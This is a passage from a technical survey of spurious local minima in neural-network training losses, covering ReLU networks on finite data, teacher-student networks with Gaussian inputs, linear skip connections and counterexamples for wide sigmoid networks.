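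Wang also proves that gradient descent from almost every starting point, with suitable step sizes, reaches the neighbourhood of a critical point, and that JJᵀ stays positive definite at every step. Wang warns that this does not guarantee an exact fit, since training can approach a critical point in the exceptional set from outside it. This happens to the parabola unit under continuous-time gradient descent from v = 1 and w = 1.1. Its Jacobian, (σ(w), vσ′(w)), keeps full rank at every finite time, but μ falls from about 0.0006 towards zero as w approaches 1.

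## ReLU networks on finite data, 2016 to 2026

In wide networks with sigmoid units, the hidden-output matrix loses rank only on a set of measure zero in weight space, so any spurious minima lie in that set. With ReLU units, by contrast, the Jacobian can have low rank throughout a region of positive volume, because each unit's slope is zero on one side of its kink and one on the other. Gradient descent can start inside such a region and stay there.

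### Units that are inactive on every example

The smallest case is one ReLU unit with no output weight and one example, x = 1 with label 1. The loss is (1 − max(w, 0))². For negative w the output is 0 and the loss is constant at 1, so every negative w is a local minimum. These minima are spurious because w = 1 fits the label exactly. The loss falls as soon as w becomes positive, so w = 0 is not a local minimum. With an output weight v added, the loss is still 1 whenever w is negative, so half of the (v, w) plane consists of spurious local minima. Ding and colleagues thought this example too easy to count against the old claim about wide networks, which concerned smooth units.

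Świrszcz, Czarnecki and Pascanu (2016), in *Local Minima in Training of Neural Networks*, treated a whole network. If no hidden unit is active on any example, the network outputs its output bias everywhere, and all the other weights have zero gradient. The point is a local minimum once the output bias equals the average label. To show that a better point exists, they pick an input whose average label differs from the overall average. With s as the suitably scaled position of an input relative to this one along some direction, three units can compute

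max(0, s + 1) − 2 max(0, s) + max(0, s − 1),

which is 1 at the chosen input and 0 wherever |s| is at least 1. Adding a multiple of this spike corrects the prediction there and changes no other.

Christof and Kowalczyk (2022), in *On the Omnipresence of Spurious Local Minima in Certain Neural Network Training*, showed that spurious local minima exist at any width, not only with three or more units. Their result covers every continuous non-polynomial activation that is constant on some interval, provided that the labels are not all equal. The dimension of the set of these minima is at least the number of parameters minus one, since only the output bias has to take a particular value. With ten inputs and 100 hidden units, that is 1,200 dimensions out of 1,201. The set has zero volume, but gradient descent reaches it from every nearby start, because the output bias moves to the average label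 while the other parameters stay fixed.

Inactivity is not the only trap. Świrszcz and colleagues give six examples with inputs −1, 0, 1, 10, 11, 12 and labels 5, 0, −1, −3, −4, −5. Two hidden units fit them exactly:

f(x) = max(0, 1 − 5x) − max(0, x − 8) − 1.

Another setting of the same network computes

f(x) = max(0, 13/3 − 3x) − max(0, x − 10) − 3.

The network fits the last three examples exactly and puts the best straight line through the first three, with a summed squared error of 8/3. After any small change to the weights, the first unit is still active on all of the first three examples and the second on none of them, so the predictions there stay on a straight line and the error cannot fall. This is therefore a spurious local minimum, even though exact learning holds. To reach the exact fit, the first unit would have to switch off at x = 1, which no small change can achieve.

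### A local copy of the best linear fit

The same idea works for almost any data set. Let a·x + c be the best linear fit to the labels, and let η be a number below all N of its predictions. One hidden unit has input weights a, bias c − η and output weight 1, and the output bias is η. The other units have positive biases and zero input and output weights. The first unit's weighted sum, a·x + c − η, is positive on every example, so the ReLU leaves it unchanged and the network outputs a·x + c.

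A ReLU network can reproduce the best linear fit to the training data with every hidden unit active on every example. The units stay active under small changes to the weights, so all nearby networks are also linear on the training set and none has a lower loss. Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018) used this construction in *Small Nonlinearities in Activation Functions Create Bad Local Minima in Neural Networks* to prove that a ReLU network with one output and at least two hidden units has infinitely many spurious local minima whenever the inputs are distinct and no linear function fits the labels. The result also covers units with slope 1 on one side of the kink and 1.001 on the other.

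It remains to find a better point elsewhere. Write ȳ for the linear prediction and place a threshold β between two neighbouring values of ȳ. For small γ, two units in the combination

max(0, ȳ − β + γ) − max(0, β − ȳ + γ) + β

output ȳ + γ above the threshold and ȳ − γ below it. The residuals of the linear fit sum to zero, so if they sum to S below the threshold, they sum to −S above it. The loss changes by −2γS + Nγ²/2, which is negative for a small γ with the sign of S. A longer argument covers data for which S is zero at every threshold.

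For the inputs 0, 1, 2 with labels 0, 0, 1, the best linear fit is x/2 − 1/6, with a loss of 1/12. The unit max(0, x/2 + 5/6) with output bias −1 gives the same predictions on these inputs. Splitting the examples after the first with γ = −1/9, which raises the first prediction by 1/9 and lowers the other two by 1/9, reduces the loss to 7/108. The single unit max(0, x − 1) fits all three labels exactly.

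Adding units does not remove these minima. At any width, every unit is active on every example in a region of parameter space with positive volume, and there the network can do no better than a linear function. The minima also exist without biases, as long as some direction has a positive inner product with every input. Yun and colleagues use the inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½) with labels 0, 0, 1. Without biases, max(0, 2x₁) − 2 max(0, x₁ − x₂) fits them exactly, while max(0, (x₁ + x₂)/3) outputs 1/3 on all three inputs and is a local minimum with loss 1/3.

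A network can have spurious local minima even if its activation is linear only on a short interval. Small hidden weights can bring every weighted sum into that interval, and large output weights can undo the scaling. Ding and colleagues used this to prove that, for almost all data with N > d + 1, the training loss has a local minimum with a positive value if every hidden layer has more units than there are inputs. This minimum is spurious if the network can fit the data exactly. Their theorem covers the ELU, which is linear for positive inputs and exponential for negative ones.

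Christof and Kowalczyk removed both the width condition and exact learning. Two units per hidden layer are enough, for any target that is not linear and any continuous non-polynomial activation that is linear with nonzero slope on some interval. Their proof shows that a network better than the best linear fit exists, without constructing one. For one hidden layer and the squared loss, suppose the linear fit were the global minimum. One unit can produce this fit, so a second unit can have output weight t = 0 and any input weights w and bias b. The derivative of the loss with respect to t at t = 0 is Σᵢ rᵢσ(w·xᵢ + b), and it would have to vanish for every w and b. The residual vector would then be orthogonal to the outputs of every possible hidden unit. But weighted sums of these outputs can produce any N numbers, so the residuals would have to be zero and the linear function would fit the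 data exactly, which contradicts the assumption that the target is not linear.

Among continuous activations that are linear on some interval, this leaves only the globally linear ones without spurious minima. The nonlinear ones have them however close they are to linear.

*Piecewise Linear Activations Substantially Shape the Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks* (He, Wang and Tao, 2020) shows that networks of any depth with several outputs have infinitely many spurious minima, under other losses as well, including the cross-entropy loss common in classification. The result holds when the hidden layers are wider than the output layer. They must be slightly wider still for activations such as |t|, where the two slopes at every kink sum to zero.

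### Networks that train into these minima

Knowing that such a point exists reveals little about how often training ends in one. Świrszcz and colleagues trained small networks on XOR and on a "flattened" variant, in which (1, 0) and (0.2, 0.6) form one class and (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.2) the other. They used plain gradient descent and Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. The table gives the share of random starts from which ReLU networks solved the task.

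| Hidden units | XOR, gradient descent | Flattened XOR, gradient descent | XOR, Adam | Flattened XOR, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23% | 16% | 28% | 7% |
| 4 | 70% | 66% | 68% | 50% |
| 7 | 89% | 86% | 97% | 69% |

The networks that failed on the flattened data were almost linear near the four points, which is consistent with getting stuck on a linear function. But a failed run doesn't prove that there is a local minimum. With three sigmoid units, gradient descent solved the flattened task every time and Adam never did.

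In *Truth or Backpropaganda?* (2019), Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues looked for linear copies on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They first proved that deep ReLU networks inherit the local minima of linear models. They then trained a linear classifier to a loss of 1.57 and started a multilayer network at a copy of it. Training left the loss at 1.57, and every unit remained active on the whole training set. The same kind of network reached a loss of 0.006 from the usual random start.

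Unusual starting biases also caused training to fail. Adding 20 to every bias gave a final loss of 2.33, and drawing the biases at random between −50 and 50 gave 2.32. Giving each of ten classes equal probability yields a loss of 2.30, so these networks had learned essentially nothing. With biases between −10 and 10, training got stuck, at a loss of 0.22, only when Goldblum and colleagues switched off momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. They concluded that networks usually avoid bad minima because researchers have tuned both the starting weights and the stochastic training methods.

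### Random slopes and the rank argument

The positive results start from activation regions, which are sets of weights that activate the same hidden units on each example. Inside a region, the prediction on example i is Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼwⱼ·xᵢ, where Aᵢⱼ is 1 if unit j is active on example i and 0 otherwise. Because A is fixed within the region, the prediction is linear in the products vⱼwⱼ. He and colleagues proved that every local minimum inside a region therefore has the lowest loss in that region. Such a minimum is spurious only if another region contains a lower loss, as happens when all units are active and the data are not linear.

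In *No bad local minima*, Soudry and Carmon (2016) used leaky ReLU units, which have a small nonzero slope s for negative inputs, and multiplied each unit's slope on each example by a separate random number. They showed that if N ≤ md, then for almost all inputs and random numbers, every local minimum where the loss is differentiable has zero loss.

Let aᵢⱼ be the resulting slope of unit j on example i. At such a local minimum,

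Σᵢ rᵢ aᵢⱼ xᵢ = 0 for every unit j.

When vⱼ is not zero, this equation is the hidden-weight equation divided by vⱼ. When vⱼ is zero, it follows from the argument for linear networks, because unit j's input weights can then change slightly in any direction without changing the loss. This gives md linear equations for the N residuals. The output-weight equations are linear combinations of these, so they add no constraints. If the md equations have rank N, all residuals are zero. For 1,000 examples with ten inputs, 100 units are enough to give 1,000 equations.

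The rank is N for almost all values of aᵢⱼ and xᵢₖ when these vary freely. The slopes aᵢⱼ of an ordinary leaky ReLU do not vary freely, because the weights determine whether each slope is 1 or s. The random factors make the slopes generic within each activation region, so the rank falls below N there with probability zero. Since there are at most 2^(Nm) regions, the rank is N at all weights simultaneously with probability 1.

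This is a strong assumption. In an ordinary network whose units are all active on every example, the slopes are all 1 and the md equations are m copies of the same d equations. The linear copies are networks of this kind. With the random factors, a unit that is active on every example multiplies each example's weighted sum by a different number, so it no longer computes a linear function on the training set. In effect, the network has mN extra constants, each tied to one training example, and none for a new input. Soudry and Carmon describe the noise as purely a tool of proof and compare it to dropout, a technique that randomly perturbs hidden units during training. But dropout normally redraws its noise at every step, usually from the values 0 and 1, whereas the theorem needs one fixed draw from a continuous distribution.

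Their experiments left it out and used ordinary ReLU units. With as many hidden units as inputs, on random data and on subsets of the MNIST handwritten digits, the training classification error reached zero once d² was at least N, and the equations had full rank in every such run. In networks with fewer than about 20 units, the equations sometimes lacked full rank. Most runs appeared to converge to differentiable points, but in some, a hidden unit's weighted sum shrank to about 10⁻¹⁶. Those runs may have ended at a non-differentiable point, where the theorem does not apply.

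### How many regions are bad

Karhadkar, Murray and colleagues kept the ordinary ReLU in *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks Have a Favorable Loss Landscape* (2023) and asked what fraction of the activation regions can contain bad minima. If the Jacobian has rank N throughout a region, every differentiable critical point there fits the data exactly, so they counted the tables A that give full rank.

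Most tables give rank N for almost all inputs. One way to see why is to split the examples into d groups of at most m and let all the inputs in group k point along the k-th coordinate axis. The rank is then N if the rows of A within each group are linearly independent. A random r × r table of zeros and ones is very unlikely to be singular, with probability at most about 0.71^r. If a table gives rank N for one choice of inputs, it does so for almost all inputs.

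Their theorem requires m ≥ N/d and m at least a constant times log(N/(εd)). Then, for almost all data, in all but a fraction ε of the 2^(Nm) tables, every differentiable critical point with nonzero output weights is a global minimum. The logarithmic condition is too weak when d is close to N, because a random table leaves a given example without any active unit with probability 2⁻ᵐ. With N = d = 1,000 and m = 8, about 98% of tables have at least one such example. If all the labels are positive, the regions for these tables can contain critical points that fit every example with an active unit and output 0 on the rest. A width of order log(N/ε) avoids this and is still a mild requirement.

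A second limitation is that many tables correspond to no weights. For inputs in general position, a single unit can produce only 2 Σₖ C(N − 1, k) of the 2ᴺ on-off patterns, with k running from 0 to d − 1. For ten examples with two inputs, that is 20 patterns out of 1,024. With five units, only about three tables in a billion are possible, so they could all fall within the exceptional fraction ε. Every table is possible when d ≥ N, but then the inputs are generically linearly independent, so a linear function fits any labels and the linear copies are already global minima.

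One-dimensional inputs avoid both problems. A unit with a bias is active on all the examples to one side of a threshold, so there are 2N patterns per unit and (2N)ᵐ nonempty regions. The Jacobian has full rank if some unit switches, in either direction, at each of N threshold positions. This is the coupon collector's problem of drawing random cards until the set is complete. Karhadkar and colleagues prove that if m ≥ 2N log(N/ε), all but a fraction ε of these regions have no bad local minima, including minima on the kinks. For 100 examples and ε = 1%, that means 1,843 units. If there are at least 2N log(2N/ε) units with output weights of each sign, most regions also contain exact fits, which form a flat set with N fewer dimensions than the region.

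Regions differ in size, so a few bad ones might fill most of the space. Karhadkar and colleagues therefore also bounded the volume. For one-dimensional inputs between −1 and 1 that lie at least φ apart, m ≥ (4/φ) log(N/ε) ensures full rank on all but a fraction ε of the cube where hidden weights and biases lie between −1 and 1. For higher dimensions they draw all the weights from a normal distribution and require

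m ≥ (8/γ²) log(d/ε) + (2/γ)(N/d + 1).

The number γ measures how well random units distinguish the examples. It is ½ for orthogonal inputs, but if two inputs are one degree apart, it is at most 1/180 and the factor 8/γ² exceeds 259,000. The bound covers the case 1 < d < N that the count leaves open, but its size depends heavily on the data.

Measured ranks are much better than this worst case. Karhadkar and colleagues drew random weights and normally distributed inputs 100 times for each setting and computed the rank of the Jacobian. The width needed for full rank grew in proportion to N, more slowly for larger d, and stayed roughly constant when d grew in proportion to N. These ranks are for random starting weights, and training may end at different weights.

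The two kinds of result do not conflict, because a theorem about most regions allows exceptions. If a network has 1,843 units and its training data are 100 one-dimensional examples that no straight line fits, then by Yun and colleagues' theorem the region where all units are active on all examples contains spurious local minima. This is one of 200¹⁸⁴³ regions, and Karhadkar and colleagues' theorem allows 1% of them to contain such minima. The region's volume is also tiny. If the inputs fill the interval from −1 to 1, a unit with normally distributed weight and bias is active on all of them with probability ¼, so ten units are all active about once in a million draws. Goldblum and colleagues' runs with large biases failed because their starting weights were not drawn this way.

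### Weight decay makes good regions rarer

Training usually adds a small penalty to the loss, λ times the sum of the squared weights, known as weight decay. *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Regularization Requires Both Large Overparametrization and Initialization* (Boursier, Bowditch and colleagues, 2025) extends the count to this loss. It proves that all but a fraction ε of the existing regions contain a global minimum and no spurious local minimum if the width m is at least of order min(Nᵈ, 2ᴺ) log(N/ε). Without the penalty, a width of order N/d keeps the share of bad regions small.

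Without the penalty, any exact fit is a global minimum, whereas the penalty selects the few with the smallest weights. Some optimal network has at most N + 1 active units, and a region is good if it contains units with the same on-off patterns. Random units must include these patterns out of all the possible ones, which is again a coupon collector's problem, but with far more coupons.

Boursier and colleagues show that orthogonal inputs require exponential width. For such inputs, the exact fit with the smallest weights uses one unit for all the positive labels and another for all the negative ones. A region can contain this fit only if some unit is active on every positively labelled example. With 20 positive labels, a unit with a random activation pattern is active on all of them with probability about one in a million.

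They also warn against predicting training outcomes from such counts. Their theorem counts every region equally, whatever its size, although normally distributed weights gave similar results in their experiments. More importantly, the count is useful mainly when training starts from large weights. When it starts from very small weights, hidden units change direction substantially, and in their example gradient descent ends at an exact fit that has few active units but not the smallest weights. Boursier and Flammarion had earlier found that even infinitely wide ReLU networks trained without any penalty can converge to spurious local minima if the initial weights are small enough.

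## ReLU networks trained to copy a network, 2017 to 2026

Many spurious minima of ReLU networks on finite data rely on units that are active on every example or on none. When the inputs fill the whole space, every unit with nonzero weights and no bias is active on some inputs and inactive on others. Since 2017, researchers have studied this case by replacing the empirical loss with the population loss.

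### Gaussian inputs and a teacher network

Each input coordinate is an independent standard normal number. The teacher network, which supplies the labels, has k ReLU units with fixed weight vectors v₁, …, vₖ. The student has m ReLU units with weight vectors w₁, …, wₘ. In the standard version, neither network has biases, all output weights equal 1, and training changes only the student's vectors. The loss is

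L = ½ E[(Σⱼ max(0, wⱼ·x) − Σᵢ max(0, vᵢ·x))²].

Exact learning holds by construction when m ≥ k, so neither a small network nor a small data set can explain a spurious minimum.

The expectation has a closed form. For two vectors w and v at an angle θ,

E[max(0, w·x) max(0, v·x)] = ‖w‖‖v‖ (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ) / 2π,

so the loss depends only on the lengths of the vectors and the angles between them. With one student unit and one teacher unit of length 1, it is

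L = ¼ + ‖w‖²/4 − ‖w‖ (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ) / 2π.

The derivative of the bracket with respect to θ is −(π − θ) sin θ, so turning w towards v always lowers the loss. If w points exactly away from v, the bracket is zero and shortening w lowers the loss. From w = 0, a small step towards v lowers it. The loss for a single unit therefore has no spurious minima.

### Two units and Tian's conjecture

Tian conjectured in 2017 that the same holds for two student units and two teacher units. Tian's analysis relied on an inequality checked only numerically and did not cover every arrangement of the student vectors. Wu, Luo and Lee proved a version in 2018 for orthogonal teacher vectors, with the student vectors fixed at length 1. In October 2026, *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* settled the conjecture for teacher vectors of length 1 at an angle of at most 90 degrees. Every critical point at which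 both student vectors are nonzero is either the global minimum, where the student has the teacher's vectors in some order, or a saddle.

The saddles form four families, described here relative to the bisector, the direction halfway between the two teacher vectors. The lengths and losses are for orthogonal teacher vectors, for which a network that always outputs zero has a loss of 0.659.

| Position of the student vectors | Lengths | Loss |
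|---|---|---|
| Both along the bisector | Any two that add up to 1.51 | 0.089 |
| Both opposite to the bisector | Any two that add up to 0.10 | 0.657 |
| One along the bisector, one opposite | 1.51 and 0.10 | 0.086 |
| Both 29° from the bisector, on opposite sides of the teacher plane | 0.85 each | 0.074 |

The last family needs at least three input dimensions. The proof first shows that the parts of the two student vectors outside the teacher plane must be parallel, which leaves a problem in three dimensions. If either vector leaves the teacher plane, both must lie in the plane spanned by the bisector and one direction perpendicular to the teacher plane. Two planar problems remain, and the proof solves both.

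The Hessian has a negative eigenvalue at each of these saddles. For example, when the teacher vectors are orthogonal and both student vectors lie on the bisector with equal length, the loss has curvature −0.60 in the direction that moves the students apart towards the two teachers, and −0.30 in the direction that moves them apart out of the teachers' plane. Training from small random weights passes close to this saddle, because both student vectors first turn towards the bisector before separating. Continuous-time gradient descent on the population loss reaches the global minimum from almost every starting point. The case of teacher vectors more than 90 degrees apart remains open.

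### Six or more units

Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that spurious minima exist for every k from 6 to 20 when m = k and the teacher vectors are orthogonal with length 1. With five or fewer units, their training runs always reached the global minimum.

Gradient descent only comes close to a critical point, so a run that stalls at a positive loss proves nothing by itself. Safran and Shamir turned such runs into proofs by bounding three quantities by computer. At the weights where a run stopped, the gradient has length at most ε and the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian is at least λ, while B bounds the third derivatives nearby. If L₀ is the loss at that point, Taylor's theorem gives, at distance t in any direction,

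L ≥ L₀ − εt + λt²/2 − Bt³/6.

When ε is small enough, the right-hand side exceeds L₀ at some small distance r. The loss everywhere on the sphere of radius r is then higher than at its centre, so the point in the ball with the lowest loss lies strictly inside and is a local minimum. A bound on how fast the loss can change shows that the loss there is not zero. Because rounding errors could invalidate the argument, Safran and Shamir computed the bounds with software that guarantees its digits are correct.

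For six units, three of 1,000 runs ended within about 10⁻⁷ of the same kind of minimum, with a loss of 0.025. If the teacher vectors are the six coordinate axes, five student vectors each closely match a different axis, with a component of 0.99 on it, −0.05 on each of the other matched axes and 0.31 on the unmatched axis. The sixth student vector points away from the unmatched axis, with a component of −0.60 on it and 0.22 on each of the others. The other five units' components on the unmatched axis make up for most of the output missing because the sixth is misplaced, so small changes that turn the sixth vector towards that axis raise the loss.

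The share of runs that ended in a spurious local minimum rose from 0.3% for 6 units to 35% for 10 and 94% for 20. Adding input dimensions preserves these minima, and random teacher vectors in a high dimension are almost orthogonal and almost equally long, so nearly all such teachers of these sizes also produce spurious minima.

### One or two extra student units

Safran and Shamir also trained students with more units than the teacher. With one extra unit, the share of bad runs fell from 35% to 0.1% for a teacher with 10 units, and from 93% to 49% for a teacher with 19. With two or more extra units, they found no spurious minima in any student with up to 20 units.

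In *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape* (2020), Safran, Yehudai and Shamir explained part of this by splitting a unit. Replacing the vector w of one unit by two vectors αw and (1 − α)w, with α between 0 and 1, leaves the function unchanged, and the new point is still critical. Adding a small vector u to one of the two and subtracting it from the other can only raise the output, since max(0, a) + max(0, b) is never less than max(0, a + b), and it does so only for inputs close to the kink w·x = 0. This lowers the loss if the student's output is too low there on average, with each input weighted by (u·x)². Moving the unsplit unit by u would also change the output on every input where the unit is active, which adds ‖u‖²/4 to the loss. Splitting the unit avoids this increase.

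Safran and colleagues proved that a spurious minimum with m ≤ k has a unit whose splitting produces a saddle, provided that the lengths of the student vectors add up to at most k. In the six-unit minimum above, the lengths add up to 5.98. They could not prove that all minima meet this condition, but every minimum they found by training networks of 6 to 100 units did. At each of these minima, splitting any unit gave a saddle.

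Extra units do not give the loss a better shape near its global minima. When m = k, each global minimum is isolated and every eigenvalue of the Hessian there is at least ¼ − 1/(2π), about 0.09. When m > k, the global minima form continuous sets, and Safran and colleagues showed that the loss is not convex in any neighbourhood of a global minimum where it is differentiable. The bound ‖∇L‖² ≥ 2μL, which would guarantee fast convergence, also fails arbitrarily close to such a minimum for every μ > 0.

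The splitting theorem covers only minima that a wider network inherits from a narrower one, but wider networks can also have minima of their own. In *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, Arjevani and Field (2022) used the symmetry of families of minima to follow them as the number of units grows. For orthogonal teachers with k = d, the entries of the student's weight matrix in each family are power series in 1/√d. Arjevani and Field could therefore treat d as a real number and calculate where an eigenvalue of the Hessian changes sign.

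In the most symmetric family, where all student vectors are alike up to a relabelling of the axes, one extra unit turns every spurious minimum into a saddle. The new negative eigenvalue is close to zero, about −0.0075 for large d, but it occurs in d − 1 independent directions. Minima in the family where one unit differs from the rest, like the six-unit minimum, are harder to remove. They exist from d = 6 with no extra unit and from d = 8 with one, and they disappear with two. These thresholds match the smallest networks in which Safran and Shamir found spurious minima, six student units for a six-unit teacher and nine for an eight-unit teacher.

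### Families of minima in high dimension

Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, wrote the critical-point equations in terms of the inner products among the student and teacher vectors. The number of equations depends on the widths of the two networks but not on the input dimension. To solve the equations, they assumed that the student units fall into two groups, those that point towards a teacher vector and those that point away from one, and that all units in a group behave alike. Each number of units pointing away gives a family of minima with its own loss value. In 10,000 simulated runs, the final losses clustered at the predicted values.

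The table gives the share of runs that ended in each family for a teacher with 17 units. The rows cover 96%, 81% and almost 100% of the runs.

| Student units pointing away | 17 student units | 18 student units | 19 student units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (global minimum) | 13.1% | 59.3% | 99.6% |
| 1 | 27.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 29.1% | 2.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.9% | 10.8% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 7.6% | 9.0% | 0% |

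One extra unit destabilises the family with a single misplaced unit, and Huang and colleagues found no stable solution in it. Families with two or more misplaced units remain stable, and they are not copies of narrower minima with a unit split or an inactive unit added. Safran and Shamir's nine-unit minimum is consistent with this, since two of its units point away from the same teacher vector. The gain from the second extra unit is less certain than the table suggests, because in another comparison in the same paper, 77.5% of runs with 19 units succeeded using gradient descent on the hidden weights.

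The minima exist only if the good units can change length to compensate for the misplaced ones. When Huang and colleagues forced the student vectors to stay orthogonal and equal in length, these families of minima could no longer exist, but training became so slow that the runs did not converge within 12 million steps.

### A teacher that defeats every width

In October 2026, Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues proved in *Removing Spurious Minima for Planar Features by Skip Connections* that, for some teachers, no number of extra units removes every spurious minimum, contrary to what these experiments suggest. Their counterexample is a teacher with three units in two input dimensions, whose vectors have length 1 and point at 0°, 150° and 240°. For every student width m ≥ 3, the population loss has a spurious local minimum with all output weights positive, even though the output weights are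 now trainable.

With three student units, the minimum has vectors at about 320°, 190° and 65° with lengths of about 1.00, 1.39 and 0.60, counting each output weight as part of the length. Its loss is about 0.004, compared with 0.97 for a network that outputs zero. To prove it exists, Zimmermann and colleagues bounded the curvature from below throughout a small box around these values and showed that the gradient at the centre is too small for the minimum to lie outside the box. The loss at the minimum is positive because the teacher's output has a kink along the line where its unit at 0° switches on, and no student unit switches there. The proof assistant Lean checked every step.

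The minimum remains a minimum in wider students when the student unit at 65° is split. The student's output along that unit's kink is too high on average, and splitting could lower the loss only if the output there were too low. Zimmermann and colleagues replace the unit with any number of units that point in the same direction and divide its output weight among them. If a small change moves these units slightly apart, merging them into one unit at their weighted average angle cannot raise the loss, because the relevant function of the angle is convex near 65°. The merged network has three units and is close to the original minimum, so its loss, and therefore the loss before merging, is at least the loss at that minimum.

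The minimum is strict for three student units and flat for more, because shifting output weight between the copies doesn't change the function. In two dimensions, every critical point with positive student output weights has at most 2k different student directions, so here even a student with a million units has at most six at such a point.

### A linear skip connection

Zimmermann and colleagues also found a change to the network that removes such minima. A linear skip connection adds a term b·x directly to the output, with a trainable vector b. It helps because

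max(0, z) = |z|/2 + z/2,

so every ReLU network is a network of absolute-value units plus a linear function. For Gaussian inputs the two parts contribute separately to the loss. Without the skip, the loss of the linear part is ⅛‖Σⱼwⱼ − Σᵢvᵢ‖², which ties the student vectors together. With the skip, b can always bring that part to zero, and only the absolute-value network remains.

With a linear skip connection, a student unit that points exactly away from its teacher vector v no longer has to rotate to match it. Since max(0, −v·x) = max(0, v·x) − v·x, the unit already computes the right function up to a linear term, which the skip connection can supply.

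The theorem states that every local minimum with non-negative student output weights has zero loss, under four conditions:

- the inputs are Gaussian and the loss is the population loss;
- the teacher's output weights are positive (the teacher may have a linear skip of its own);
- the teacher's vectors lie in a single plane, whatever the input dimension;
- the student has at least as many hidden units as the teacher.

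At a local minimum with non-negative output weights, all student units that contribute to the output lie in the teacher's plane, with or without the skip. For absolute-value units, only the line through each vector matters, not which way it points. Zimmermann and colleagues showed that at a spurious minimum the student lines would all be different and would alternate with the teacher lines around the half-circle. A student with more units than the teacher has too many lines to alternate this way. At equal widths the lines can alternate, but the loss then has an explicit direction of negative curvature, so the point is a saddle.

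The theorem does not apply to the six orthogonal units of Safran and Shamir, because their vectors span six dimensions, not a plane. It also does not rule out minima at which some student output weights are negative. Zimmermann and colleagues conjecture that the restriction to a plane is unnecessary, but their proof depends on the order of lines around a circle, an order that has no counterpart in higher dimensions.

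### From the population loss to finite samples

If the population loss has a strict spurious minimum, the empirical loss on a large enough training set has a spurious minimum nearby. The population loss on a small sphere around the strict minimum exceeds the loss at the centre by a fixed margin. With enough examples, the empirical loss is close to the population loss throughout the ball, so it is also higher on the sphere than at the centre and has a local minimum inside. That minimum is not global, because its loss is positive while the teacher's weights fit every example. Safran and Shamir used the same reasoning to extend their result from orthogonal teachers to almost orthogonal ones. The argument does not cover the flat minima of Zimmermann and colleagues at widths above three.

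Guarantees that there are no spurious minima do not carry over as easily to the training loss. In the two-unit problem, the population loss has no spurious minima at nonzero vectors if the teacher vectors are at most 90 degrees apart. But with 20 Gaussian examples in ten dimensions, there is a 50% chance that some vector has a negative inner product with every example. If both student vectors are close to such a vector, neither unit is active on any example, so the point is a spurious minimum of the training loss unless all the labels are zero. With 40 examples, the chance falls to about one in 1,900.

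Training that draws a fresh example at every step has no fixed training set, so it avoids the problem. Huang and colleagues show that in high dimension, with a small enough learning rate, such training follows gradient descent on the population loss, so the families of minima in their table also trap it.

Zimmermann and colleagues extend their skip theorem to a fixed training set, but only for points whose empirical loss is the lowest within a ball of fixed radius r around them. Under the conditions of the population theorem, all such points with non-negative output weights fit the data exactly once the sample represents the Gaussian distribution accurately enough. The required accuracy depends on r, and the proof gives no explicit sample size. It is still unknown whether a large sample also excludes ordinary spurious minima, whose loss need only be the lowest in some neighbourhood, however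 small.

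## Wide networks with smooth units do have spurious local minima, 2019 to 2026

Most known spurious minima of ReLU networks on finite data depend on the linear pieces of the activation. A sigmoid has no linear piece and its slope is never zero, so those constructions do not apply to it. They were therefore little evidence against the old claim that a network with at least as many sigmoid units as training examples has no spurious minima, although the claim's 1995 proof had a gap. In 2018, Yun and colleagues gave examples of spurious minima for sigmoid and tanh units, but with two hidden units and three training examples, one unit fewer than the claim requires.

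Ding and colleagues first conjectured that over-parameterised networks have no spurious local minima on generic data for a class of activations that includes every smooth, strictly increasing function. They proved this for one training example and then for two. Their proof broke down at three examples and three units, which led them to a counterexample.

### One example and two examples

For a single unit and a single example with a nonzero label, the condition that rules out spurious minima is that the activation is nonzero at all of its own local minima and maxima. Ding and colleagues proved this for a unit with a bias.

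Suppose the condition holds and the network's prediction is wrong. If the hidden unit's output is not zero, changing v alone lowers the loss, because the loss is convex in v. If the output is zero, the activation takes both positive and negative values arbitrarily close by, so a tiny change to the bias (and to v, if v is zero) gives the prediction the same sign as the label and lowers the loss. Conversely, if the activation has a local minimum or maximum where it equals zero, as the parabola unit does, then one sign of v keeps every nearby prediction at zero or on the wrong side of it, which creates a spurious local minimum.

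Tanh meets the condition even though it is zero at t = 0, because it crosses zero there. The activation t² fails, and t² + 0.01 passes. Ding and colleagues also list (t − 0.01)² as safe, but this is a mistake because the function is zero at its minimum, t = 0.01, and so fails their condition.

Their theorem for two examples covers two hidden units, different scalar inputs, and analytic activations with σ(0) ≠ 0 and a slope that is never zero. Both this result and the one for a single example extend to wider networks. Gori and Tesi's 1992 argument also covers two examples. It requires only nonzero slopes and linearly independent input vectors, and with the constant input for the bias, (1, x₁) and (1, x₂) are linearly independent. It does not require σ(0) ≠ 0, so it includes tanh.

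With d inputs and a bias, up to d + 1 generic examples are linearly independent. The smallest case this doesn't cover is three examples with one input, which is where the proof of the conjecture failed.

### Three examples and any number of units

One example uses the inputs −1, 0 and 1 with labels 0, 3 and 0, and a network of m sigmoid units with biases. Every input weight is 0 and every bias is −1, so each unit outputs σ(−1) = 1/(1 + e) ≈ 0.269 on every example. The output weights can be any positive numbers that sum to 1 + e ≈ 3.718, which makes the network output 1 everywhere. The residuals are then 1, −2 and 1, and the sum of squared errors is 6.

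To check that this is a local minimum, change all the weights slightly and let f′ᵢ be the new prediction on example i. The new sum of squared errors is

Σᵢ (rᵢ + f′ᵢ − 1)² = 6 + 2 Σᵢ rᵢ(f′ᵢ − 1) + Σᵢ (f′ᵢ − 1)².

The last sum is never negative. The residuals add up to zero, so the middle sum equals Σᵢ rᵢf′ᵢ, and the loss can fall only if this is negative. Written out for the new weights w′ⱼ, biases b′ⱼ and output weights v′ⱼ, it is

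Σⱼ v′ⱼ [σ(b′ⱼ − w′ⱼ) − 2σ(b′ⱼ) + σ(b′ⱼ + w′ⱼ)].

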